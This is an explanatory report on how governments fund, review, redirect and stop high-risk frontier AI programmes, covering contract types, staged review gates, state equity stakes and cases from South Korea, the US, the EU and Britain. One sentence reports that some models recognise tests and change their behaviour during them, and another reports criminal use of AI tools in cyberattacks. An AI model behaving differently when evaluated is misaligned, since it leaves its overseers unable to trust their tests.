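# How governments fund, review, redirect and stop high-risk frontier AI programmes

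## What governments pay for, and why the power to stop matters

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. These systems can write, program, translate and analyse, while an older kind of AI system did one job, such as reading licence plates. Companies build the leading systems, mostly with private money. Governments also pay for frontier AI by buying access to finished models, hiring developers to adapt them to public work, financing new models and helping to build data centres. A government that starts paying will eventually have to decide whether to continue, and how much it can still change by then depends largely on the terms it agreed at the start.

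A programme is a publicly funded effort with a budget, a goal and one or more developers. A developer is a company, consortium or laboratory that builds the model. A government uses a procurement contract to buy goods, services or research under its general purchasing rules. The U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts* (2021) requires American agencies to use one when they mainly want to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government", and allows them to use one in any other case where they consider it appropriate. A grant supports work that serves the public, and the government receives nothing for its own use. A university group that studies how models fail would be a typical recipient.

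An investment makes the government a part-owner, with a share of any profit. South Korea has chosen this route for the frontier AI project it plans to start in 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the science ministry wants equity so that the public can eventually share in the returns. The ministry may hold that equity through a special purpose company, a company set up for a single project.

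### Four things public money can buy

The simplest purchase is access to a model that already exists. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gives military commands and headquarters staff access to commercial models through a shared Army workspace, according to its July 2025 announcement, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (CDAO, 2025). South Korea wants to do something similar for its whole population. Its science ministry's 2027 budget proposal set aside 250 billion won for a chatbot and software agents running on Korean models. Officials expect the money to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 processors, enough for 10 million users a day, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (Seo, 2026, in Korean). If either government stopped paying, people would lose a service, but the owners could keep running their models.

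Paying to adapt a model requires more thought. In the same July 2025 announcement, CDAO made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps rather than answering one question at a time as a chatbot would. The government ends up with a model it does not own and everything built around it, including database connections, permissions, instructions and staff who have learned the model's quirks. If the government then drops the developer, it loses the model, and what remains may need considerable rework before it fits another one.

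Training produces a new model. A developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a computing cluster, which adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. South Korea's frontier project is an example of government-funded training. Nam put the planned public share at 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), of which 3.9 trillion would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do the training) and 800 billion would buy training data. Seo put the intended amount of data at roughly one trillion tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. A funder who pulls out halfway through a training run leaves behind an unfinished model that may be worth very little and a large number of valuable chips.

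All of this depends on computing sites, which are buildings with power, cooling and networks. The South Korean proposal also includes 795.6 billion won for AI data centres, AI for robots and other machines, and AI chips, up from 298.1 billion the year before. Seo described the data-centre part as money for home-grown components, demonstrations and test beds. A site outlives any model trained in it, and can go on to serve another programme or a commercial tenant with no connection to the government.

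Actual budgets mix these categories. About 83% of the public money in South Korea's "model" project (3.9 of 4.7) is for processors. If ministers lost faith in the model in 2028, they could in principle stop work on it and use the chips for something else, provided the state, or a company it controls, still had the right to allocate them. When Nam reported the plan in October 2026, the ministry had not settled the project's structure.

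### What makes a frontier programme high-risk

Any ambitious public project can fail expensively, but a frontier AI project can also fail because the frontier advances while the work is under way. South Korea launched a contest for a national model in 2025. By October 2026, Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, was saying that competition had entered a completely different phase since April, when the American company Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos. The contest would continue, but its focus would shift towards industry-specific uses, and a new and far larger project would pursue the frontier.

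Nobody can reliably predict what a given training run will produce, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More than 100 experts wrote this survey of the evidence, which the countries at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned. They found that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). They also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026).

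A funder has to commit money for chips and data before anyone knows what they will yield, and once the model arrives, the tests that should inform the next payment are unreliable. Reviewers can still spot a programme that is late or plainly weak, but they will find it much harder to notice that a model is stronger than expected in a way nobody thought to test.

A contract can resolve most problems between a government and the developer it pays, but a frontier model can also harm people who never signed anything. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, as the AAP release noted. If such a tool encrypts a hospital's records, the hospital has no contractual claim against the ministry that paid for the model's training. The developer and its funder both have reasons to continue, while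 some of the people with the best reason to want a halt have no say in the decision.

These problems are an argument for the power to stop a programme early because some of its results are permanent. The clearest example is the release of a model's weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, copy and modify them, and neither the developer nor its government can recall the copies. The safety report's experts found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). Publication also has benefits, including outside scrutiny and less dependence on one supplier, so this is not a reason never to publish. However, a funder with doubts has to act before publication, because cancelling the contract afterwards saves some money but does not undo the release.

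Knowledge is also hard to undo, though less dramatically. Engineers who have learned how to train a large model take that skill to their next employer, and a published method stays published. Buildings are partly reversible. An owner can empty a data centre, sell the chips and let the hall to someone else, usually at a loss, but no one can recover the construction money or the years the grid operator spent on the power line. "Irreversible" can therefore mean that no one can undo a result, or only that undoing it would be expensive.

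### Why a funder would tie its own hands

Even when so much is uncertain, a government has a reason not to keep the right to walk away at any moment, for any reason, without paying. The developer can anticipate that the government might use that right.

A developer that has spent heavily on something with little use outside one customer's project is in a weak position, because the customer can leave or threaten to leave to get a lower price. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A sensible developer foresees it and spends less, or stays out of the project.

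An invented example gives the size of the effect. Suppose a developer must spend 100 now on staff and equipment for a government's project. It gets back 130 if the government stays to the end, and can salvage 40 if the government leaves. With *p* as the probability that the government stays, the project is worth starting when

130*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 100,

which works out at *p* > 2/3. A developer that thinks the government has an even chance of losing interest will decline, even though the finished project would have been worth having. Now let the government promise 30 in compensation if it leaves early. The developer's return in the bad case rises to 70, and the threshold falls to *p* = 1/2. The government has kept its right to stop and has put a price on it.

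So commitment and the power to stop do conflict, but less than they first appear to. Investors most fear an exit that is arbitrary or uncompensated. Compensation is still a cost, though, and it falls due just when the government has decided that the programme is not worth more money.

The argument also applies much more strongly to some purchases than to others. A company that sells the same model to thousands of businesses does not need a ministry's promise before it builds the next version, but a consortium asked to build a national model, with hardware that only this project justifies, needs a fairly firm one. South Korea's frontier project will test how firm that promise must be, because companies that join must match the government's investment with private money, and they will want to know what happens to that money if a later government changes its mind.

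### Public money next to private money

To gauge how much influence public money buys, the table compares it with the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft. In January 2026 the four companies were on course to spend at least $640 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By the end of October their combined forecasts had reached $720–740 billion, a range that *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reported. The table uses the midpoint, $730 billion.

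| Sum | US dollars | Share of $730 billion | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements with four developers, 2025 | $0.8 billion (4 × $200 million) | 0.11% | A ceiling: the most the government may spend |
| South Korea's frontier AI project, planned for 2027 | $3.48 billion | 0.48% | Planned purchase of equity |
| South Korea's AI and semiconductor spending, proposed for 2027 | $16 billion | 2.2% | A budget that covers far more than frontier models |
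| Four US technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 100% | Forecast spending on long-lived assets |

The $16 billion figure comes from President Lee Jae Myung's budget speech of 2 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). It includes the frontier project, so adding the two South Korean rows together would count that project twice. Seoul also has a National Growth Fund, which mixes state and private money and plans to put over 10 trillion won ($7.5 billion) into AI-related sectors in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*. The "AI-related" label is broad and covers projects in batteries and biotechnology.

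These figures measure different things, so the percentages are useful for little beyond orders of magnitude. The government may spend far less than a ceiling allows. A budget authorises spending within a year. Capital spending includes buildings and equipment, some of which have little to do with AI, and excludes most salaries. The definition also affects the figures within the private column. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) explained that a July estimate by the data firm FactSet came close to $800 billion for 2026 because it included finance leases and customer prepayments.

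The South Korean figure is also uncertain. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with 9.4 trillion won for the science ministry's AI work, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). Seo's September figures for the same three items add up to nearly the same amount (3.85 + 0.8 + 0.025 = 4.675 trillion), so the plan probably survived largely intact. But SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* reported that the ministry had published only about two pages of outline, and neither outlet gave a separate figure for the frontier project.

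The gap between public and private spending remains large under any definition. Five companies (the four above and Oracle) spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in one quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the full Pentagon ceilings in just under eight hours and South Korea's frontier project budget in about a day and a half. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity, a reduction larger than South Korea's entire planned spending on its frontier project. Private funding can also fall. PYMNTS cited a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI infrastructure companies to announce a cut within six months.

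The Pentagon can stop using a developer's model, but on these numbers its departure would barely reduce the money available to build the next one. It may have other kinds of influence over a developer that a spending comparison does not measure. In South Korea, by contrast, the attempt to compete at the frontier might end altogether if the government stopped paying. Companies in the national contest told the ministry that competing at that level would take something like the new pooled project.

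Three questions remain about any programme. The first is who can stop it, whether the official who signed the agreement, a minister, a parliament, or the developer, by refusing the terms. The second is how much compensation, lost time and repeated work stopping would involve. The third is who will hold the weights and chips, and employ the people who know how to use them, once the public money has ended.

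## Funding instruments and the rights that come with them

When a government chooses how to pay for a programme, it largely determines how far it can later review, redirect or stop the work. A ministry that reimburses costs can demand to see the developer's accounts, but one that offers a prize may not know who is competing until someone claims the money. The terms described below are typical, but individual agreements differ, sometimes widely.

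### Paying for effort or for results

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the developer's approved expenses as they arise, usually with a fee on top. The developer promises only its best efforts, so the government bears most of the cost of an overrun, although the contract normally sets an estimated cost beyond which neither side has to continue. Because the government is paying for expenses such as salaries and electricity, it gets audits and timesheets to check them. These records can show how much processor time a developer used, but not what the resulting model can do. A funder that wants to test unfinished models has to negotiate for that right.

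Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays a set sum for a specified result. The developer keeps any savings and covers any overrun, while officials can inspect what is delivered but have little right to know what it cost to produce. This works well for buying a thousand licences to an existing chatbot, but is awkward for a new frontier model because the contract has to specify in advance what the model will do, which even developers struggle to predict. The parties can split the price into milestone payments so that the developer receives some of the money earlier.

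In a prize competition, the government announces a target and a reward, competitors finance their own attempts, and the organiser sees only what they submit. Winners usually keep what they made, subject to the competition's rules. The government can close the competition if it loses interest, but this will anger entrants who have already spent money.

### What a failed project costs each side

A hypothetical project has a budget of 100, costs 150 and fails completely. Nobody stops it early, nothing is worth salvaging, and the figures exclude fees, interest and administration. Under cost reimbursement, the government agrees to fund the overrun. Under a fixed-price contract, the price is 100, due on delivery of a working model. The milestone contract also totals 100, with 20 for assembling the data, 20 for a small trial model, 20 for completing the main training run and 40 for passing the final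 tests. The developer earns the first three payments but not the last. The prize is 100.

| Arrangement | Government loses | Developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement | 150 | 0 |
| Fixed price, due on delivery | 0 | 150 |
| Milestone payments | 60 | 90 |
| Prize | 0 | 150 |

Every row adds up to 150, because the instrument only divides the loss. The fixed-price and prize rows are the same, but a prize entrant can withdraw when it sees costs pass 100, having lost only that amount. A fixed-price contractor has promised a result, so if it quits it may owe damages as well. A prize can also increase the total loss, since several companies may enter. If three enter and each lose 150, they lose 450 between them, while the government still loses nothing.

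Those zeros flatter the government, since developers will see the risk coming and charge for it. Suppose half of all such projects succeed at a cost of 100 and half fail at a cost of 150, for an average of 125. A developer that earns money only on success needs a price *P* such that

½ × *P* ≥ 125,

so *P* must be at least 250. The government then pays nothing for the failures and 250 for each success, an average of 125, which is exactly what cost reimbursement would have cost it. In practice the price would be higher still. A small company may not survive enough failures to collect on the average, so it will want something extra for the danger of going under. Governments are usually better placed to absorb a loss of this size than the start-ups they hire.

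The funding instrument also affects whether the developer wants to stop. If a cost-reimbursed project starts to fail after spending 100, the developer has no financial reason to say so, because the funder will cover the next 50. A developer on a fixed-price contract wants to stop spending, or at least to spend less on anything the final test does not measure. Safety testing is an obvious candidate for cuts unless the contract makes it a condition of payment.

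### Why AI companies avoid ordinary defence contracts

Most American agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules. An other transaction agreement (OT) is exempt from most of those rules, and the parties negotiate most of its terms. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) investigates why this difference might matter to a company.

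Bowne, a US military lawyer, used business databases and LinkedIn to identify 370 American firms whose AI products the military might want. Of these, 153 agreed to take part and 111 completed a 73-question survey. Most respondents were senior executives or directors. He then interviewed 15 of them, chosen for a range of experience, location and company size, and stopped when the interviews produced no new themes.

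About 76% of the firms had a positive or very positive opinion of the Department of Defense, and only 8% had a negative one. Their complaints were about the buying process. About 86% rated the speed of award and funding as extremely or very important, 84% said the same of freedom to revise the product during the contract, and 83% said so of the ability to negotiate intellectual property rights.

Ordinary contracts suit each of those wishes badly. A FAR competition starts with officials stating a requirement, which presumes they already know what will solve their problem. But an AI developer often cannot say what is feasible until it has seen the data and talked to the people who will use the system. Losing bidders also have more scope to protest against a FAR award, which causes delays. Intellectual property is a bigger problem, because the defence department's standard clauses tie rights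 in software to when it was developed, and as Bowne pointed out, that changes every time someone retrains a model. In an OT competition, bidders propose their own solutions, and the parties can settle ownership in whatever way suits the product. Negotiating these terms takes time, so an OT is not necessarily quicker.

Bowne asked firms in the survey whether they would prefer a FAR contract, and 39% disagreed, 14% agreed and 47% had no view. He reasonably discarded the question because many respondents had too little defence experience to know the difference between FAR contracts and OTs. The survey therefore does not show that AI companies prefer OTs. He bases his case for OTs on comparing what firms said they valued with what the two legal systems allow, with the interviews as support.

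The sample was also not random, and companies that want no involvement with the military were presumably the least likely to answer a military lawyer. A quarter of the respondents earned 70% or more of their revenue from the department. Around 84% would have counted as small businesses, so the findings apply better to start-ups than to the few companies that can train a frontier model.

The flexibility of an OT leaves the government with fewer guaranteed rights. Most clauses in a FAR contract come straight from the regulations, so the government gets the standard rights to inspect the work and end the contract even if its negotiator does a poor job. Fewer of an OT's terms are set in advance, and if nobody writes in an audit right or a no-fault exit, the government may not have one. The clauses that are negotiated will tend to favour whichever side can more easily walk away, which strengthens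 the position of a company with plenty of private customers.

Other transaction agreements (OTs) are also harder for outsiders to examine than standard contracts. Anyone can read the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and work out roughly what a standard contract permits without seeing the contract. The terms of an OT are in the agreement itself, which governments seldom publish in full. Losing bidders file fewer protests over OTs, so fewer details become public that way. This makes it much harder for a legislature or a journalist to establish whether a programme can be stopped.

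### Grants and computing time

A grant pays for research over a set period, within an agreed budget. If the work costs more, the recipient has to find the difference or do less. The agency receives reports on progress and spending, and the recipient normally owns what it discovers. If the agency wants to stop funding the work, it usually withholds the next instalment.

A government can withdraw even more easily before anyone signs an agreement. The Genesis Mission is a US programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade, using AI. In July 2026 the Energy Department selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168 and companies only 19, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Under the terms in the same announcement, the department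 can cancel negotiations and drop a project for any reason before it issues the money, so a researcher who hires staff on the basis of the announcement risks never receiving the funding.

The sums are modest for a national mission. *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the largest award, $60 million over three years, goes to a project at Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve reactor development time. It also cites a White House figure of $5 billion in federal commitments to the whole mission. FedScoop reported that the Pentagon was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in the next.

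Winning teams also receive computing time and access to AI models. Recipients cannot use computing time for other things, as they could with cash, and the operator can see how much each account uses. A project that needs more than its allocation cannot finish its work. A government that owns the machine can close an account and give the capacity to another team the same day, which makes computing time one of the easiest forms of support for it to withdraw.

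Some of the computing in the Genesis Mission, however, belongs to companies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits, cloud infrastructure and access to models as well as direct funding. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) reported that 24 organisations, including Anthropic, AMD and Amazon Web Services, had joined in December 2025 by signing memorandums of understanding. Such a memorandum normally records an intention without obliging anyone to pay, so a company could probably leave as easily as the department could.

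### Promising to buy

On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU, the body through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together, opened a competition for up to seven "AI gigafactories" (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Each would eventually hold at least 75,000 advanced processors, a scale the EU does not have now. Industry consortia will build and run the sites, and the public partners will buy access time.

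In an early list of answers, EuroHPC JU offered consortia a choice between public capital at the start and payments for computing time over about five years, with the total adjusted for the consortium's cost of capital. By June, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) described only the purchase of computing time, with quarterly payments for what the site had delivered.

A rough calculation shows what the public side gains. Suppose the upfront contribution would have been €100 million and the consortium's investors want 10% a year. Five equal payments at the end of each year have the same value if each is

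100 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ €26.4 million.

If everything goes well, the public buyers pay €132 million instead of €100 million. If the site closes after two years, they have paid €53 million and owe nothing for the computing they never got. The extra €32 million is largely interest, but it also pays the builders to bear the risk of failure. Builders who need the money early will have to borrow it, which should be easier with a signed contract from a public customer.

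The preliminary terms from June give the public funders considerable influence, though they cover at most a third of the investment in computing equipment. A governance body with seats for the European Commission and the contributing states could demand information about planned changes to a site's finances or ownership. Any substantial change of control or purpose would need its approval, as would any access deal with a non-EU entity that raised security concerns. The consortium could not move processors elsewhere without consent.

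The power to stop lies mostly in the budget. On the June figures, a medium-sized site would receive €200 million from the EU and member states in its first phase and perhaps €800 million more in a second, and a large site would receive twice as much in each. Four medium and three large sites would come to €2 billion in the first phase and €8 billion in the second, which matches the total of up to €10 billion from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The second phase depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. In its early answers, EuroHPC JU foresaw no "no-go" decision between funded phases, but the second phase would not go ahead without funding even if no such decision were made. Four-fifths of the public money could therefore fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to a site's performance.

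National budgets are already slowing the project down. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline for bids has moved from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. The deadline for medium sites moved because member states needed more time to commit their money.

Britain has tried a purer version of the same idea, the advance purchase commitment, in which a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets a stated standard. The developer pays for development and any overrun, but can show investors a guaranteed first sale. The British commitment covers chips for running trained AI models, and ministers modelled it on the state's purchases of COVID vaccines, according to the press report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. In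 June, the government raised the commitment from £100 million to £150 million as part of a £750 million public supercomputer, and promised an award that summer (*UK AI Hardware Plan*, 2026). No award notice appears to have followed by early December.

Compared with a prize, this arrangement leaves the government with something it can use. It is also harder to get out of, because the government has to take the chips if they pass the test, even if a better chip has come out in the meantime.

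The British government also pays companies directly for development and lets them keep the intellectual property. On 2 December it announced the first two contracts from a £180 million research procurement scheme on these terms, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Doubleword will receive £2 million for work on cheaper computing. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the Ministry of Defence swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath, which would make it easier for the ministry to leave other contracts.

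### Lending and owning

A government that lends money expects it back whether or not the project works. The borrower bears the first loss, and the government loses whatever the borrower cannot repay. With a loan guarantee, the government pays nothing unless the borrower defaults, when it pays the bank. Loans and guarantees usually come with rights to financial information and conditions on what the borrower may do with its assets. A lender can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks those conditions, but doing so may bankrupt the company and destroy the lender's chance of recovering the money. Britain's export credit agency, UK Export Finance, offers guarantees that AI hardware firms can use to finance expansion.

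A government that buys an equity stake pays early, and the company has no duty to return the money. An overrun hurts all the shareholders, either because the shares lose value or because the company has to sell new ones. The government's inspection rights depend on the terms of its shares, and a small investor in a large funding round may get little beyond regular accounts. Such an investor also cannot order a halt, though it can sell its shares if it finds a buyer.

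The table sets the nine instruments side by side.

| Instrument | When money moves | Who bears an overrun | What the government may inspect | Who owns the result | How the government gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement contract | As costs arise | Mostly the government | Accounts and work in progress | Depends on the contract's data and software clauses | Ends the contract and settles costs to date |
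| Fixed-price contract | On delivery or in instalments | Developer | The product | Depends on the contract; sellers keep existing products | Rejects a faulty product, or ends the contract and pays compensation |
| OT | As negotiated, often at milestones | As negotiated | As negotiated | As negotiated | As negotiated |
| Grant | During the work | Recipient, who may do less | Progress and spending reports | Usually the recipient | Withholds the next instalment |
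| Prize | After success | Entrants | Submitted entries | Usually the entrant | Closes the contest |
| Advance purchase commitment | On delivery of a product that meets the standard | Developer | Test results | Government owns the units it buys, developer the design | Hard to leave if the product passes |
| Public computing time | Government pays for the machine; the user gets no cash | User, whose job stays unfinished | Use of the machine | Usually the user | Closes the account |
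| Equity stake | At the start | Shareholders | What the shares entitle it to see | The company | Sells the shares |
| Loan or guarantee | Loan at the start; guarantee only on default | Borrower first, then the government | Financial condition | Borrower | Calls in a loan after a breach; a guarantee normally runs its term |

### When the overseer owns shares

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, a state investor with £500 million for young AI companies, started work in April 2026. It soon joined a $1.1 billion funding round for the developer Ineffable Intelligence, as TechRepublic's *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure* reported. According to the UK government, it had taken equity in five start-ups by August, and the fifth was the chip designer OLIX. In November it backed another chip designer, Fractile, in a round that valued the company at more than £5 billion, according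 to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*.

Each investment gives the state a reason to want the company to do well. That is the point of investing, but it complicates any later decision to stop the company's work. Suppose a government can save an amount *C* by cancelling a project, owns a share *s* of the developer, and expects the news to cut the developer's value *V* by a fraction *d*. On paper, cancelling leaves it better off by

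*C* − *s* × *d* × *V*.

Suppose a government owns 2% of a company worth £5 billion, and cancelling its project would cut the company's value by 30%. The government's shares would lose £30 million. If cancelling saved the government £20 million, it would still be £10 million worse off, so an official who looked only at the accounts would let the project continue. If the government held no shares, the same official would cancel it.

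A finance ministry can lose £30 million without much trouble, so the sum alone would rarely be the deciding factor. I expect political embarrassment to matter more, since the minister who has to halt the project may have appeared publicly with its founders. An owner has some reason to be careful, because a disaster would also wreck the share price. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm the project does to other people, so their incentive to be careful is weakest when the possible harm is largest.

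Keeping the investor and the overseer in separate offices helps, though both still answer to the same cabinet. The problem is larger in the United States, where the government took roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 in exchange for grants it had already awarded, and still decides which advanced chips American companies may export. South Korea's planned stake in its frontier project would put its science ministry in a similar position.

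The British state now owns shares in OLIX and Fractile, which are also natural candidates for its £150 million purchase commitment because the hardware plan names them among the country's leading AI chip firms. An award to either would probably raise the value of the state's shares. Nothing public suggests that this has influenced the choice of supplier, but a rival that loses the contract will have good reason to ask who made the decision and what they knew about the shares.

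## Why paying in stages is worth money, and when it fails

With most of these instruments, a government can pay for a small first phase and look at the results before deciding whether to fund the rest. The planned decision point between two phases is called a review gate. Being able to decide later, with more information, has a value that economists call option value. An invented programme illustrates how large that value can be, and how quickly it disappears when exits are costly or reviews are bad.

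### A programme with three possible endings

Phase one, a small trial model, costs 20. Phase two, the full training run, costs 80. The programme has a 30% chance of ending well, with a model worth 250, and a 50% chance of ending poorly, with a model worth 40. It also has a 20% chance of ending dangerously, with a model so harmful that its value is −200. These values include the effects on everyone the model affects.

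A government that commits the full 100 at the start can expect

0.3 × 250 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × (−200) − 100 = 55 − 100 = −45,

so it should not start. Now suppose the trial model reveals which ending lies ahead, and the government pays for phase two only if the ending is good. It always spends 20, and three times in ten it spends another 80 to get 250:

−20 + 0.3 × (250 − 80) = 31.

The technology and the odds are the same, but the right to stop has added 76 to the programme's value, so it is now worth having. Of this, 20 comes from leaving poor models unfinished. Finishing one would cost 80 more and return only 40, so stopping avoids a loss of 40, with a probability of 0.5 (0.5 × 40). The other 56 comes from leaving dangerous models unfinished, which avoids a loss of 280 with a probability of 0.2 (0.2 × 280).

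Stopping also costs money, because the developer will usually want a settlement. If each stop costs 15 and the government stops seven times in ten, the average cost is 10.5, which leaves 20.5.

| Ending | Probability | Commit everything | Stop unless good | Stop unless good, each stop costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.3 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Poor | 0.5 | −60 | −20 | −35 |
| Dangerous | 0.2 | −300 | −20 | −35 |
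| Expected value | | −45 | 31 | 20.5 |

So far the review has been perfect. Suppose instead that reviewers mistake a share *m* of the dangerous cases for good ones. For each mistake the government pays 80 and society suffers 200, where a correct stop would have cost 15, so the mistake makes things worse by 265. Dangerous cases come up one time in five, which makes the programme's value

20.5 − 0.2 × 265 × *m* = 20.5 − 53*m*.

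That reaches zero when *m* is about 0.39. If reviewers approve four of every ten dangerous models, the government would do better not to start, even though it uses a gate.

The threshold also depends a lot on the size of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 200, each mistake costs 1,065 and the break-even error rate falls to just under 0.10. A government can't solve this just by stopping more often, because false alarms are expensive too. Wrongly stopping a good model loses the 170 it would have earned and costs another 15, so a false alarm rate of *f* reduces the programme's value by 55.5*f*. On these numbers, a rate of 37% also wipes out that value. It is hard for a reviewer to measure danger well enough to stay below either threshold.

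### Harm, delay and rivals

The example assumes that no harm happens before the gate. But a trial model can leak, or its developer's staff can learn a technique that someone else then misuses. If half of the dangerous case's harm happened before the review, stopping would prevent only the other half, and the programme's value would fall from 20.5 to 0.5.

A review also takes time, and a frontier model loses value during the delay. If a good model lost 68, or 27% of its value, the remaining 20.5 would disappear. The frontier moved far enough in six months to make South Korea rethink its national contest, so a review that delays work by a few months could easily cause a loss that large.

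If another developer is about to release an equally dangerous model, stopping still saves the 80 but may prevent little of the harm. Supporters of a troubled programme can nearly always make this argument, and officials will struggle to check it because it depends on what a competitor is doing in private.

The example also assumes that the government learns everything it needs to know from a trial that uses a fifth of the money, which is unrealistic for a frontier model. If the trial revealed nothing, phase two would have an expected value of 55 − 80 = −25, the government would always prefer to stop for 15, and the first 20 would have bought no useful information.

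### Why developers may not believe the threat

Even with perfect information, a government may not stop when it said it would. Suppose the gate is delayed, and officials learn that the model is poor only after spending 30 of the 80 for phase two. Finishing would cost another 50 and produce something worth 40, a loss of 10, while stopping would cost 15. Finishing is therefore cheaper, even though the programme as a whole will lose 60.

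Once the government has spent more than 25 of the 80, the remaining cost is below 55 and finishing a poor model is cheaper than paying the settlement. A review after that point can still catch a dangerous model, but a government that minimises its losses will let a poor one through. A higher settlement brings that point forward, and if the settlement is above 40, finishing a poor model is cheaper even at the gate.

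Developers can make the same calculation. If they expect a rescue, they have less reason to avoid proposing weak projects. The economist János Kornai described this pattern, now known as the soft budget constraint, in socialist economies, where firms knew the state would cover their losses. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed how it can arise without political pressure to save jobs.

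In their model, an entrepreneur knows whether her project is good or poor, but the bank does not. A good project takes one period and one unit of capital. A poor one returns nothing after the first period and needs a second unit of capital to finish. The entrepreneur is worse off if the bank stops her project, but gets private benefits, such as perks or a better reputation, if she completes it.

A poor project costs 2 in total and returns, for illustration, 1.3 if finished, so it loses 0.7. After the first period, the bank has already spent 1. Stopping then would leave it down 1, while finishing would leave it down only 0.7, so the bank keeps paying. The entrepreneur foresees this and applies for the loan. The bank would have liked to promise never to refinance poor projects, but both sides would want to drop that promise after the first period.

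If the first bank instead has only one unit of capital, the second unit has to come from another lender. The first bank can raise a poor project's return by supervising it closely, but the second lender cannot see how much it supervised and demands a share of the return. Since the first bank keeps less of the benefit, it supervises less, and the expected return falls to, say, 0.8. Nobody will put in 1 to get back 0.8, so the threat to stop is now believable and entrepreneurs with poor projects stay away.

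The argument probably applies more strongly to a ministry than to a bank. Dewatripont and Maskin noted that the contrast grows if the central funder cares about everyone's gains rather than only its own profit. A ministry that counts the developer's jobs and reputation as benefits has even more reason to keep funding the project.

Private co-funding may help, depending on when the companies pay. If the companies that match South Korea's investment in its frontier project pay at the start, both sides will have sunk money by the first review, and both may prefer to finish. In the economists' model, discipline comes from needing a new funder who has spent nothing yet. Requiring each new phase to attract fresh outside money would come closer to that.

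### Throwing good money after bad

A government that lets a poor project continue because finishing it costs less than stopping has at least compared the remaining costs correctly. People may also continue when finishing isn't cheaper, because stopping would mean admitting that they chose badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played a manager making an investment decision.

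In the exercise, a struggling company had $10 million to invest in one of two product lines. Some participants chose the line themselves, while others read that someone else had chosen it. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two lines. When the original choice had done badly, participants who had made it gave that line more of the new money than those who had not.

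The finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a translated version of the scenario to Polish speakers and analysed 365 responses, about 50% more than in the original study. Participants put more money into the product that was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, they were not asked to justify their first choice in writing, as Staw's participants had been, and this may have affected the result. According to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a 2022 attempt had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

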